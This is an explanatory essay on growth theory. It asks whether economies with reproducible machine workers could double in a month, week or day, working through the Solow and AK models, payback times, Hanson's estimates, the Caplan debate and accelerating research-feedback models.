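# Could an economy double in a month, a week or a day? What growth theory allows when labour and capital can both be reproduced

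## The question and the growth theory behind it

Economic growth is an increase in the goods and services an economy produces. Economists usually measure it using gross domestic product, the market value of a country's final output in a year, or gross world product, the same total for all countries. Davidson (2021) reports in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that output per person in the richest economies has risen by about 2 per cent a year since 1900. World output, which also reflects population growth, doubled between 2000 and 2019, according to the research funder Open Philanthropy.

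Some researchers think economies could grow far faster if machines could do all the work that people now do. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, the economist Robin Hanson projected that output in the next economic era would double every week to month, compared with about every 15 years in the industrial era. He extrapolated those numbers from earlier jumps in the growth rate, but he also describes an economic mechanism in Overcoming Bias' *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*. Factories can already double physical capital (machines, buildings and equipment) in a few weeks to a few months. Human workers multiply much more slowly, and more capital is of little use without more workers. If factories could make substitutes for nearly all workers, the supply of workers would no longer hold back growth, and Hanson argues that standard growth theory then makes a doubling every month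 or so plausible.

Growth theory consists of simple mathematical models, and how strongly they support a doubling time of a month, a week or a day depends on their assumptions and inputs.

### Doubling times and growth rates

Suppose output grows at a continuous rate of g per year. After t years it has multiplied by eᵍᵗ, where e is about 2.718. Setting that factor equal to 2 and solving for t gives the doubling time:

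doubling time = ln 2 / g ≈ 0.693 / g

With a continuous rate, growth compounds at every instant, so the rate differs from the percentage rise over a full year. At a continuous rate of 0.69 a year, output rises by 100 per cent in a year, because what the economy adds in January is already growing by February.

| Doubling time | Continuous growth rate per year | Output after one year, starting from 1 |
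|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 0.046 | 1.05 |
| 1 year | 0.69 | 2 |
| 1 month | 8.3 | 4,096 |
| 1 week | 36 | about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ |
| 1 day | 253 | about 7.5 × 10¹⁰⁹ |

The last column assumes that the pace holds for the whole year. Doubling every month would then multiply the economy by 2¹², or 4,096. At one doubling every 15 years, the same increase would take 180 years. By Hanson's count in IEEE Spectrum, the world economy had doubled only ten times in the entire industrial era, two fewer than in a single year of monthly doubling.

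Much of the literature uses a lower threshold. Davidson defines "explosive growth" as world output growing by more than 30 per cent a year, and at 30 per cent output doubles in about 2.6 years. Doubling in a month requires a continuous growth rate some 32 times higher. Even a sound argument that explosive growth is likely therefore falls far short of showing that an economy could double in a month, let alone a week or a day.

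### Production functions

Every growth model contains a production function, a formula that gives output from the level of technology and the amounts of the inputs, usually capital and labour. A model also needs rules for how the inputs change over time. An input is endogenous if the model explains its growth, as when people invest part of output in new machines. It is exogenous if the modeller takes its path from outside the model, for example by using United Nations population projections for the future workforce. The distinction matters a great deal for the speed of growth because only an endogenous input can respond to a rise in output.

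A production function has constant returns if doubling all the inputs named in it doubles output. The standard defence of this assumption is that production can be copied. In *Paul Romer*, a review of that economist's work, Jones (2019) gives the example of a firm that doubles its production of computers by building an identical factory across the street and filling it with equivalent workers and materials. The argument works only if every input can be doubled. In *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth*, the article behind most later growth models, Solow (1956) points out that assuming constant returns to capital and labour amounts to assuming that no scarce resource, such as land, stays fixed while they grow.

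Diminishing returns occur when one input increases and the others stay fixed. A second computer on a worker's desk adds less than the first, and a tenth adds almost nothing. Most production functions in growth theory have diminishing returns to each input separately but constant returns to all inputs together.

The most common example is the Cobb-Douglas function:

Y = A Kᵃ L¹⁻ᵃ

Y is output, K is capital, L is labour and A is the level of technology. The exponent a lies between 0 and 1. Because the exponents add up to one, doubling both K and L doubles Y.

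In a competitive market, the exponents also equal each input's share of income, which economists can check against data. Each unit of an input earns its marginal product, the extra output that one more unit would bring. For capital in this function, that is aY/K. Multiplying by the K units in use gives aY, so owners of capital receive the fraction a of all income and workers receive the remaining 1 − a. Hanson interprets the exponents the same way in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, but warns that they give only lower bounds on the shares if they add up to less than one.

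IEEE Spectrum puts a at roughly one-third, which means wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries. This is an approximation, because labour's share of national income has fallen markedly since the 1980s (Axios, *The AI boom belongs to capital, not workers*, 2026), and a Cobb-Douglas function with a fixed exponent cannot reproduce that fall.

When a is one-third, returns to capital diminish sharply. Doubling the capital stock with the same workforce raises output by only 26 per cent, since the cube root of 2 is 1.26. Doubling output by adding capital alone requires eight times as much capital.

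### The Solow model

Robert Solow's model has one good, which people either consume or add to the capital stock. They save and invest a constant fraction s of output. The labour force grows at a rate n for reasons outside the model. Solow reduces the whole system to one equation for r, the amount of capital per worker:

change in r = s f(r) − n r

Here f(r) is output per worker, s f(r) is the new capital per worker funded by saving, and n r is the new capital per worker needed each year to equip additional workers. If saving exceeds that requirement, capital per worker rises. But each increase adds less to output than the one before, while the capital needed to equip new workers rises in proportion to r. In the Cobb-Douglas case, the two terms are equal at some positive level of r, and the economy moves towards that level from any starting point with some capital. At that level, capital,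 labour and output all grow at the rate n.

A small example shows the slowdown in a Cobb-Douglas economy where a is one-third and the workforce and technology are fixed. People save 20 per cent of output, and 5 per cent of the capital stock wears out each year. (Solow counts output after subtracting wear; here wear has its own column.) Capital and output both start at 1 in the units used here.

| Capital | Output | Investment | Wear | Growth of capital per year | Growth of output per year |
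|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 15% | 5% |
| 2 | 1.26 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 7.6% | 2.5% |
| 4 | 1.59 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 2.9% | 1.0% |
| 8 | 2.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |

Output initially grows at 5 per cent a year. Growth slows towards zero as capital approaches eight times its initial level and output approaches twice its initial level, where all investment goes into replacing worn-out machines. A higher saving rate raises this limit, but even if people saved everything they produced, output would level off at about 4.5 times its initial level.

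Long-run growth must then come from population growth and improving technology, both of which the model takes as given. If technology improves at a rate x per year, output in the Cobb-Douglas case eventually grows at the rate n + x/(1 − a). The division by 1 − a arises because better technology raises output, which raises investment, and the additional capital raises output again. (Solow's article mistakenly gives output a lower long-run growth rate than capital in this case. Capital grows at the rate sY/K, which can stay constant only if output grows as fast as capital.) With 1 per cent growth in population, 1 per cent improvement in technology and a at one-third, the economy grows at 2.5 per cent a year and doubles in about 28 years.

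A monthly doubling is far outside the model's ordinary range. By the same formula, technology would have to improve at a continuous rate of 5.5 per year if the population were constant. At that rate, the same machines and workers would produce 256 times as much at the end of each year as at its beginning.

The slowness comes from an assumption that Solow mentions only in a footnote: "capital cannot be used to produce labor." Trammell and Korinek (2023) centre their review of the field, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, on the same point. Capital is a reproducible input, meaning that people can increase it by spending output on it, but human labour is not. As output grows, capital accumulates and labour does not, so labour becomes the scarce input and holds output back.

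Solow's article contains an exception. In one of its examples, capital can produce output without any labour, and each unit of capital yields at least b units of output however few workers there are per machine. If the saving rate s multiplied by b exceeds the growth rate of the labour force, the economy's growth rate tends towards s times b instead of settling at the labour force's growth rate. Economists now call this pattern AK growth, meaning steady exponential growth with output proportional to a single reproducible stock. The case was a mathematical curiosity in 1956, but it would become the relevant one if machines could replace workers.

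### Technology as a product

In Solow's model, technology improves by itself. Endogenous growth theory explains where the improvements come from. In the best-known version, Romer's *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990), they come from firms investing in search of profit. Any number of people can use the same idea at once, which is not true of a machine, and economists call this property nonrivalry. A second computer factory needs its own workers and equipment, but nobody has to invent the computer again. As Jones explains, doubling all the physical inputs therefore doubles output, and doubling the stock of useful ideas as well more than doubles it. Output can then feed back into growth by paying for more capital and by paying for research that makes all capital more productive. So far the feedback through research has not made growth accelerate in rich countries. Davidson notes that the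 number of researchers has grown exponentially over the last 80 years, while output per person has grown at a constant rate.

### Three senses of "consistent with growth theory"

The claim that growth theory allows a monthly doubling can mean that a model yields a growth rate of 8.3 per year for some values of its parameters. This is a weak test, because even the Solow model with a fixed human workforce meets it if we assume that technology improves 256-fold each year.

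A stronger claim is that real production could reach such values. Whether it could depends on how much output machines yield, how quickly they wear out, how long new factories take to build and what share of output people are willing to reinvest. Growth theory shows how these quantities combine into a growth rate, but their values have to come from engineering, industrial statistics and evidence about how people save.

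An economy that doubles every month is eight times larger after three months and 4,096 times larger after a year. Keeping up that pace for a year depends heavily on the assumption that no scarce resource stays fixed. In Overcoming Bias, Hanson expects an era of monthly doubling to last only a year or so before something else changes.

Writers fall into three broad camps. Hanson holds that growth theory sets no upper limit once factories can produce substitutes for workers, so an economy might double in a month or less. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1*, a 2026 analysis of American industrial data, concludes that a fully automated economy using present production methods could double in about a year. Its sequel, *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3*, shortens this to four to eight months by assuming that known methods can be used more flexibly. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation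 and Future A.I*, expect growth to pick up only slowly, because output depends on every task and the tasks still left to people hold back the rest.

These views conflict less than the numbers suggest. Jones and Tonetti's model also produces explosive growth in one of its two scenarios, but only once machines have taken over the last of the tasks that hold output back. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* assumes that they have done so, and treats forecasts of slow growth as implicit forecasts that full automation will not happen. Hanson also assumes automated labour, but disagrees with that analysis about how quickly a stock of machines, mines, power stations and factories can make a copy of itself.

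## The case that theory sets no upper limit: workers built like machines

The slowdown in the Solow model disappears if we change one assumption and let people use output to buy workers, just as they buy machines.

### From diminishing returns to AK growth

Take the same production function as before, Y = A Kᵃ L¹⁻ᵃ, but let L be the number of machine workers. These could be robots, or computers running software that does mental work. One unit of output buys one unit of ordinary capital, K, and p units of output buy one machine worker. The replacement cost of everything the economy uses in production is then

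X = K + pL

The owners divide X between ordinary capital and machine workers. Spending one more unit of output on ordinary capital raises yearly output by aY/K. Spending it on machine workers buys 1/p of a worker and raises yearly output by (1 − a)Y/(pL). If one of these gains is larger, moving some spending towards it raises output, so the best split makes them equal. This happens when K = aX and pL = (1 − a)X. If a is one-third, a third of the stock is ordinary capital and two-thirds is machine workers.

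Putting these amounts back into the production function gives

Y = A (aX)ᵃ ((1 − a)X/p)¹⁻ᵃ = B X

B = A aᵃ (1 − a)¹⁻ᵃ / p¹⁻ᵃ

The exponents on X add up to one, so output is proportional to the total stock. B stays constant as long as technology and the price of a machine worker don't change. Trammell and Korinek derive the same expression from a model in which owners can turn equipment into robots at a fixed rate.

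If people save a share s of output and a share d of the stock wears out each year, the stock grows by sBX − dX a year. Dividing by X gives the growth rate:

g = sB − d

This is AK growth. X does not appear in the formula, so the economy does not slow down as it gets larger. In the earlier Solow example, capital grew at 15 per cent a year only at the start, but with reproducible workers and B equal to 1, the same rates of saving and wear keep growth at 15 per cent indefinitely.

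The speed of growth now depends on B, and the model sets no upper limit on B. The level of technology, A, can be any positive number, and p can be as close to zero as the modeller likes. A growth rate of 8.3 a year, which doubles the economy every month, is as consistent with the equations as a rate of 0.05.

### Payback time

B is the output that a stock of capital produces in a year, divided by the cost of replacing that stock. Its inverse, 1/B, is the payback time: how long the stock takes to produce its own replacement, counting everything the replacement needs. If people reinvest all output and nothing wears out, g equals B. The doubling time is then 0.693/B, and so

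payback time = 1.44 × doubling time

The payback time is longer than the doubling time because new capital starts producing as soon as it exists, and so contributes to the doubling.

| Doubling time | Output per year per unit of capital (B) | Longest payback time that allows it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.69 | 17 months |
| 1 month | 8.3 | about 6 weeks |
| 1 week | 36 | 10 days |
| 1 day | 253 | 1.4 days |

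Consumption tightens these limits. If people reinvest only half of output, a monthly doubling requires a payback time of about three weeks. Wear at today's rates, 5 per cent of the stock a year, hardly matters when the growth rate is 830 per cent.

The same accounting can describe the present economy. Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, counted every form of capital, including people's skills, and estimated that in 1995 the world used 56 per cent of its capital to make more capital, at a return of 15 per cent a year before wear. Multiplying the two gives 8.4 per cent, and subtracting 5 per cent for wear leaves 3.4 per cent, the growth rate of the world economy. The saving share and the return are rough estimates, because he inferred them from growth rates and a somewhat arbitrary assumption about how much of the benefit investors keep. At the same saving share, a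 monthly doubling would need a return of about 1,500 per cent a year, a hundred times his estimate for 1995.

Physical capital alone gives a similar result. In a rich economy, the stock of buildings, machines and equipment is worth roughly three years of output. Suppose machine workers cost nothing, but each piece of equipment still needs its current crew and produces its current output. Capital then produces roughly a third of its value each year. Even if all output is reinvested and nothing wears out, the economy grows by at most about 33 per cent a year and takes a little over two years to double.

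An economy growing as fast as possible would build a different mix of capital from the one it has now. It could stop building houses and put the resources into steelworks and robot factories. The first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* gets a doubling time of about a year by making that adjustment.

### How cheap a machine worker would have to be

The Cobb-Douglas function allows much faster growth than 33 per cent, because in that function extra workers always raise the output of a given machine. A rough calibration shows how far this goes. Let y be the yearly output of one human worker today, let capital equal three years of output, and set a at one-third. Keeping technology at its present level, the formula for B becomes

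B = 0.37 × (y/p)^(2/3)

Here p is the cost of a machine that does as much work in a year as one person. The table assumes full reinvestment, no wear and no delay in building.

| Cost of a machine worker, as a multiple of one person's yearly output | B per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.11 | 6 years |
| 1 | 0.37 | 23 months |
| 1/10 | 1.7 | 5 months |
| 1/100 | 7.9 | 32 days |
| 1/1,000 | 37 | 7 days |

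If a person produces $150,000 of output a year, machine workers would have to cost about $1,400 each for the economy to double in a month, about $150 for it to double in a week, and around $8 for it to double in a day.

Owners begin to build machine workers only when the cost falls to six years' output. Above that cost, ordinary equipment for human workers is the better investment. Trammell and Korinek argue that the economy will eventually reach this point if machines that can do all work are possible at any price, because wages will rise until even expensive robots are worthwhile. Their argument is about when full automation arrives, not how fast the economy then grows. At the threshold, B is only 0.11. With 20 per cent saving, new investment adds 2 per cent to the capital stock each year, less than the 5 per cent lost to wear. Fast growth from copying capital begins only after technology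 has pushed B well above 0.11.

The lower rows of the table also apply the production function far outside the range of any economy so far. When a machine worker costs a hundredth of a person's yearly output, the best split gives each one a six-hundredth of the equipment that a human worker has today. Six hundred machine workers then share the tools and buildings that one person now uses, and according to the formula they produce 71 times as much as that person. If equipment needs a more or less fixed crew, most of the six hundred have nothing to do, and B stays close to one-third however cheap they are. A monthly doubling would then need equipment that is far more productive for its cost than today's.

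This is also why a short payback time for a single robot doesn't show that the whole economy could double as quickly. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* gives the example of a $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of a person paid $30 an hour. It pays for itself after 1,000 hours, or six weeks, which is the payback time the whole economy would need to double in a month. But $30 is the price of an hour's work while human workers are scarce, and the robot also needs tools, materials and a building. Suppose a person works 2,000 hours a year and wages are two-thirds of output. The robot then does the work of 4.4 people, and each person's worth of work costs about 8 per cent of one person's yearly output. With these figures, the formula above gives a B of about 2. Once robots are plentiful, an hour of their work is worth about $7 instead of $30, the payback time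 for the whole economy is six months, and the doubling time is four months.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also works from the rate of return on robots. It suggests that a robot population growing only from its own earnings could double in months, and adds that the number of robots could at first rise even faster, because outside investors would rush to pay for more. But the world economy has no outside investors, so its growth rate cannot exceed B for long.

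### Hanson's model of machine intelligence

Hanson built a more cautious model in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*. It has three kinds of input:

Y = A Lᵅ Kᵝ Mᵞ

L is labour, human or machine. M is ordinary computers, which assist workers without replacing them, and K is all other capital, including education and training. Hanson treats computers separately because their price has long fallen much faster than other prices. A machine worker is also a kind of computer, so its price falls at the same pace.

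Hanson sets the exponents at 0.25 for labour, 0.5 for other capital and 0.02 for computers. They add up to 0.77, so doubling every input raises output by only about 70 per cent. The model therefore has diminishing returns even when labour is reproducible, and copying capital cannot sustain growth by itself. Hanson chose these exponents to keep his estimates low and to get a steady growth rate. Other assumptions raise the estimates. New capital of every kind is available the instant someone pays for it, and nothing wears out.

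Owners build machine workers once the wage they can earn makes them as good an investment as ordinary computers. From then on the number of workers no longer depends on human births. In steady growth, with a constant interest rate, the growth rate of output is

g = (growth of A + α × growth of human population + γ × rate of fall of computer prices) / (1 − β − γ)

Before machine workers exist, α is 0.25 and γ is 0.02. Afterwards labour behaves like computers, so its exponent is added to γ, which rises to 0.27, and α falls to zero. Hanson assumes that general technology grows by 1 per cent a year, population grows by 1.5 per cent a year, and computer prices halve every two years, a continuous fall of 34.7 per cent a year. The first three rows below reproduce his results. The last row keeps his other numbers but holds computer prices constant.

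| Case | Numerator | Denominator | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human workers only | 0.010 + 0.004 + 0.007 = 0.021 | 0.48 | 4.3% | 16 years |
| Machine workers | 0.010 + 0.094 = 0.104 | 0.23 | 45% | 18 months |
| Machine workers, with some jobs reserved for people (α = 0.05) | 0.010 + 0.001 + 0.076 = 0.087 | 0.28 | 31% | 27 months |
| Machine workers, constant computer prices | 0.010 | 0.23 | 4.3% | 16 years |

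The tenfold jump in growth comes almost entirely from falling computer prices. Without machine workers, cheaper computers barely affect the economy, because ordinary computers have an exponent of only 0.02 in the production function. With machine workers, the same fall in prices applies to inputs with a combined exponent of more than a quarter. If computer prices stayed constant, machine workers would raise growth only from 2.9 to 4.3 per cent.

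This matches Hanson's estimate, in an IEEE Spectrum article for a general audience, that the ability to make workers on demand "could easily double or quadruple growth rates". That would cut a doubling time of 15 years to between four and eight. For the rest of the speed-up, he relied on falling computer costs and faster innovation in computing.

The model is also very sensitive to the sum of the exponents. When Hanson raises all three by 20 per cent, and lowers general technical progress to keep growth before automation the same, the doubling time falls from 18 months to less than six. The numerator hardly changes, but the denominator shrinks from 0.23 to 0.076, and growth rises to about 150 per cent a year. For a monthly doubling the denominator would have to be about 0.014, so the exponents would have to add up to almost exactly one. At exactly one, returns are constant and the model becomes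 an AK model. If computer prices kept falling in that case, growth would keep accelerating instead of settling at a steady rate. Growth can also fail to stay steady in Hanson's variant where technology improves with production experience.

Economists usually assume constant returns, as Hanson acknowledges, so he had reason to call his figures conservative. But raising the sum of the exponents from 0.77 to 0.985 is enough to cut the doubling time from 18 months to one month, and nobody can measure that sum precisely enough to choose between the two.

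Hanson then checked whether the jump depends on machines becoming able to do every job at once. In a second version of the model, the human advantage varies between jobs, and computers first take over those where it is smallest. Growth still rises by about as much. If the human advantage is three times as large at the 75th percentile of jobs as at the 25th, machines could go from doing 25 per cent of job types to 75 per cent in four years, assuming output per person grows by 22 per cent a year in the meantime.

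### The general result

Trammell and Korinek show that the essential result does not depend on the Cobb-Douglas form or on falling computer prices. In the 2025 revision of their review they start with machines and people as perfect substitutes. Writing B for output per machine and C for output per human worker, their production function is

Y = B K + C L

If machines and output are measured in the same units, B is the number of machines one machine can build in a year. With B constant, the capital stock and output grow exponentially at a rate that tends towards sB − d. Human workers go on producing as much as before, but their share of output shrinks towards zero as machines multiply. In this equation, output grows at close to the rate sB from the moment the first machines go to work, even while people outnumber machines, because people can also invest what human workers produce.

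None of this requires technical progress. With full automation and unchanging technology, the economy grows at a constant rate, which is far above today's if B is large. If improving technology also raises B, growth accelerates.

The result does not require perfect substitution. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input replaces another. Below one, the scarcer input caps output, and adding more of the other achieves little. Above one, output can keep growing through the abundant input alone, although the scarcer one still helps. Trammell and Korinek put the present elasticity between capital and labour at one or lower, which is why machines have not set off this kind of growth. But the elasticity can change. If machines can do every task, they become perfect substitutes for labour, whatever economists measured before. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), which approximates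 a largely automated economy by an AK model, capital and labour may be complements at any given level of automation, but substitution comes to dominate as machines take over more tasks.

The review also considers an economy in which machines can replace workers in making other machines, but consumer goods still need human labour in a Cobb-Douglas function. Capital then grows without limit, but consumption grows at only a times capital's growth rate. If a is one-third and capital doubles every month, consumption doubles every three months. If labour and capital are harder to substitute in consumer goods than the Cobb-Douglas function allows, consumption grows only as fast as human workers become more productive. So robot factories that copy themselves every month would not be enough to make the whole economy double every month.

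The review gives no estimate of B. It concludes that full automation would dramatically raise growth "unless the saving rate is negligible" or machines copy themselves very slowly. That conclusion is consistent with a doubling time of five years or five weeks.

### The Age of Em

The best-known attempt to put a number on B is Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016), which assumes that brain emulations become cheap and asks what society would result. An emulation, or "em", is a computer model of a particular human brain, detailed enough to behave as the original would. Hanson's main reason for expecting fast growth is again that factories could turn out workers as well as machines. He also expects stronger competition and the greater importance of computers to contribute. He gives little weight to emulations' potential to think much faster than people, and expects innovation to matter less than it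 does today because most growth would come from adding inputs.

Hanson's estimate of a few weeks comes from the pattern of earlier jumps in growth and from how long factories now take to produce their own mass in goods. In a passage that Bryan Caplan quotes on Econlib, an economics website, Hanson starts from 3D printers that can print about half of their own components in three days. If the other half took equally long, a printer could copy itself in a week. If it took ten times as long, the printer would need five weeks. Hanson bases his range of a few weeks to a few months on these figures, and he uses one month for the rest of the book.

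The five-week copying time is the payback time of a printer that receives its plastic, metal and electricity from elsewhere. The same payback time for the whole economy would fit a monthly doubling, but an economy that doubles must also double the mines, chemical plants and power stations that supply the printer, because they are capital too. A factory that makes its own weight in goods every month likewise starts from materials and parts made by other factories. Hanson's figures show that one stage of production can be fast, but the payback time in the AK model covers all the stages together and can be many times longer.

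### Caplan's objection

Caplan, an economist and colleague of Hanson's, granted the technology for the sake of argument but called monthly doubling the book's "single craziest claim". In his June 2016 review on Econlib, he argued that zoning rules alone could prevent such growth, and that even the most welcoming governments impose many other regulations. He added that natural resources and good locations would run short, and that if emulations were bad at any crucial task, people would have to do it at human speed. He wrote that he would be amazed if emulations even doubled the world's growth rate. In a shorter statement on Econlib, he went further, saying the world economy would never double in a year, whatever happens with AI.

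Hanson answered in *Caplan on Age of Em* that the same reasoning would have ruled out the earlier jumps from foraging to farming and from farming to industry. Obstacles may well have delayed those changes, but people eventually overcame them. He accepted that regulation could also delay the start of an emulation economy, but he doubted the obstacles would last, because removing them might let one city or nation quickly dominate the world.

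Caplan replied on Econlib (2016) that monthly doubling means overcoming "an accelerating series of bottlenecks", because bigger and faster changes meet more obstacles. Simple arithmetic supports him. If every input doubles each month except one, which doubles every two months, then after a year the economy has only 1/64 as much of that input as it needs to keep the original proportions. This shortage arises even though the input is growing faster than almost anything in economic history.

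Hanson had made the underlying point himself in a 1998 article. He wrote that most production requires land, raw materials, energy, waste disposal and regulatory approval, among other things, and that an input which keeps lagging behind the others limits the growth of the whole process. He concluded at the time that no single technology was likely to produce very fast growth quickly. Human-level machines are the strongest candidate for an exception, because labour goes into everything and wages make up most of income, but they remove only the limit on labour.

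The two economists also disagreed about how to judge a claim with no precedent. Caplan put the chance of monthly doubling, given emulations, at one in a million at best, because almost all fantastic predictions turn out to be false. Hanson objected that this was intuition, not analysis. Neither estimated how much any particular bottleneck would slow growth. In a comment under Caplan's shorter statement, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky asked which part of the infrastructure no amount of technical progress could double within a year. Caplan's list has no obvious answer. Governments can change zoning rules. Doubling in a year requires a payback time of 17 months, about half of what the present ratio of capital to output implies. Doubling in a month requires a payback time of six weeks, and Caplan's list is a much more serious objection to growth that fast.

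In *Caplan Debate Status*, his summary of the dispute, Hanson noted that Caplan seemed to accept that standard growth models can predict far faster growth once factories make substitutes for workers. Caplan objected that Hanson applied those models mechanically to a situation they "never" had to describe. The six hundred workers sharing one person's equipment are an example of such a situation.

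## When technology also improves: doubling times that shrink

In an AK economy, the doubling time is constant because each unit of capital always produces the same output. Better technology raises that output and shortens the doubling time. If the economy funds the research that improves technology, higher output can fund more research, and the doubling time can keep shrinking.

If technology improves at a fixed pace regardless of output, growth accelerates too slowly to make monthly doubling feasible. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, analyses this case. Output is technology A times capital K, A improves at a constant rate x, and a share s of output is invested. Before depreciation, output grows at the rate x + sA, which rises roughly exponentially because A does. Suppose the economy starts by doubling every year and technology improves by 1 per cent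 a year. The growth rate then takes about 70 years to double and about 250 years to reach monthly doubling. By that time the economy would have doubled some 1,100 times, growing by a factor of about 10³³¹, which no supply of matter could support. Better technology can produce monthly doubling only if research speeds up along with the economy.

### The feedback through research

Take the production function Y = A Kᵃ L¹⁻ᵃ with a fixed number of people, and let capital do research as well as produce goods. A simple equation for the production of ideas is

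growth rate of A = c Kᵇ / Aʰ

The exponent b measures how far research depends on capital instead of people, and the constant c covers the human researchers, whose number is fixed. The exponent h measures how much harder ideas become to find as technology advances. If h is 3, then after each doubling of A, improving technology by another 1 per cent takes eight times as much research. Aghion and colleagues use an equation of this kind, and interpret a as the share of production tasks that machines have taken over and b as the share of research tasks.

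For technology to keep improving at a constant rate, Aʰ must rise in proportion to Kᵇ, so A must rise in proportion to K to the power b/h. Substituting this into the production function makes output proportional to K to the power a + b/h, where a is the direct effect of more capital on output and b/h is its effect through research.

If a + b/h is greater than one, output, and therefore investment, rises faster than the capital stock, so growth accelerates. If the sum is one, growth stays exponential. If it is less than one, growth fades to zero unless the number of people keeps rising.

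The table sets h at 3, about the value for the whole economy in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note on how fast robots could multiply.

| Tasks that machines do | a | b | a + b/h | Growth with a fixed number of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-third of production, one-third of research | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.44 | Fades |
| One-third of production, all research | 1/3 | 1 | 0.67 | Fades |
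| Three-quarters of both | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1 | Stays exponential |
| All of both | 1 | 1 | 1.33 | Accelerates |

The top row is a crude picture of the present economy. Growth has not faded in rich countries, because the number of human researchers has kept rising. The second row fits the conclusion of Trammell and Korinek's review that automating research would speed up the transformation of the economy but might not bring it about alone. With these numbers, automated research would be enough only if h were below 1.5.

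Once machines do all production, a equals one and the sum exceeds one for any value of h. The growing difficulty of finding ideas then slows the acceleration but cannot prevent it. Davidson answers the objection that research has diminishing returns by arguing that an economy able to build its own researchers can increase research effort faster than ideas become harder to find.

The third row is a borderline case, and anything above it accelerates. As Aghion and colleagues point out, growth can therefore explode before machines do everything. (Trammell found that the last step of their published proof is wrong. He and, separately, the AI model ChatGPT 5.2 Pro have since given valid proofs.) But this result relies on the Cobb-Douglas function, in which plentiful machines can make up for scarce people. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below one, the tasks left to people hold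 back growth, which explodes only after machines have taken over every task.

Real economies have many technologies, and progress in one helps research in others. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models such an economy with two feedback loops, a technological one in which research sectors improve one another and an economic one in which higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to ideas. In a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI, full automation of software research and only 5 per cent automation in other sectors produce a singularity, meaning infinite output, within six years. Bottlenecks do not change this result if tasks are automated fast enough.

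That is a much lower threshold than the three-quarters in the table. One possible reason is that ideas become harder to find much faster in some fields than in others. Forethought's figure for computer chips is 0.2, compared with 3 for the whole economy. A sector like chips can improve very quickly once machines do its research, and the outcome depends on how much it helps the slower sectors.

### Learning by doing

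Hanson gets a similar feedback without any research sector. In a variant of his machine intelligence model, people learn from production itself. General technology rises with all past output, raised to a power φ. The price of computers falls with all past use of computers, raised to a power ψ. The steady growth rate is

g = α n / (1 − β − φ − γ/(1 − ψ))

Here n is the growth rate of the human population, and α, β and γ are the exponents for human labour, other capital and computers. Hanson sets φ at 0.23 and ψ at 0.89, which gives the same growth and fall in computer prices as his main model before machine workers arrive.

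He then moves a small part of labour's exponent to computers, as if machines took over a few per cent of human work. When α falls from 0.25 to 0.241, the doubling time drops from 16 years to 13 months. In his main model, where technology improves at a fixed pace, the same change cuts the doubling time only to 14 years. At an α of 0.24 there is no steady growth rate, and growth keeps accelerating.

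This happens because the denominator starts close to zero, at about 0.088. The formula divides γ by 1 − ψ, which is 0.11, so moving 0.01 from labour to computers lowers the denominator by 0.09 and makes it negative.

The 4 per cent figure depends on the values of φ and ψ, which Hanson chose to reproduce past growth, so it should not be read as a prediction of how much automation would set off an explosion. Other pairs of values would give a different threshold. Machines have taken over far more than 4 per cent of human work since 1900, while growth in the richest countries has stayed roughly constant, so the economy is probably not this close to an explosion. Hanson assumed fixed technical progress in the rest of the article, to avoid results that depended on peculiar features of a model.

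### Why accelerating models reach infinity

Suppose the growth rate doubles each time the capital stock has doubled m times. If the stock starts at 1 and X is its size later on, the growth rate is

g = g₀ X^(1/m)

where g₀ is the growth rate at the start. Since X grows at the rate g, the growth rate itself rises at the rate g/m. It follows that 1/g falls by 1/m every year. The doubling time is 0.693/g, so it falls by 0.693/m every year, in a straight line.

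If m is 3 and the economy starts by doubling every 12 months, the doubling time shortens by 2.8 months a year. It is 9.2 months after one year, 6.5 after two, 3.7 after three and 0.9 after four. After 4.3 years it reaches zero and output becomes infinite.

Aghion and colleagues call this a Type II explosion. In a Type I explosion, such as an AK economy whose technology improves at a fixed pace, the growth rate rises without limit but stays finite at every date. The difference matters little in practice, because a Type I explosion also eventually passes any physical limit.

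Infinite output is impossible, so at least one of the model's assumptions must fail before the date when it predicts infinite output. A doubling time that falls in a straight line to zero passes through an hour, a second and a microsecond, and factories would be unable to copy themselves fast enough long before then. These models assume that new capital starts producing the moment someone pays for it, and that research improves technology without delay or end. The date of the singularity is the latest point at which these assumptions could all hold, not a forecast of what will happen then.

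Davidson replies to this objection that every model applies only within limits, and that a model can be informative before it breaks down. This is a good defence of a forecast of 30 per cent growth a year. With m at 3, output in the model becomes infinite about eleven years after growth reaches that rate, and the model could be roughly right for most of that time.

This kind of model gives weaker support for monthly doubling. The time left until output becomes infinite is always 1.44 × m times the current doubling time, so for values of m between 1 and 5, an economy that doubles every month is between six weeks and seven months from infinite output. Anyone who uses the model to argue for monthly doubling is relying on it close to the point where it must fail, and has to explain why it would fail after the economy reaches monthly doubling and not before.

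### How many doublings it takes to speed up

Forethought estimates m from experience curves, which show how costs fall as an industry produces more. If the cost of making a robot halves, and nothing else limits robot production, the growth rate of robots doubles. So m is the number of times production has to double before costs halve.

The note collects estimates of the number of doublings: 1 to 10 for chemicals, 1 to 2.5 for computer hardware, 2 to 10 for both energy and agriculture, and 3 for the aggregate economy. The only figure for robots is 1, from the investment firm ARK Invest, which does not provide the raw data. Forethought concludes that the number of robots will probably double one to five times before its growth rate doubles.

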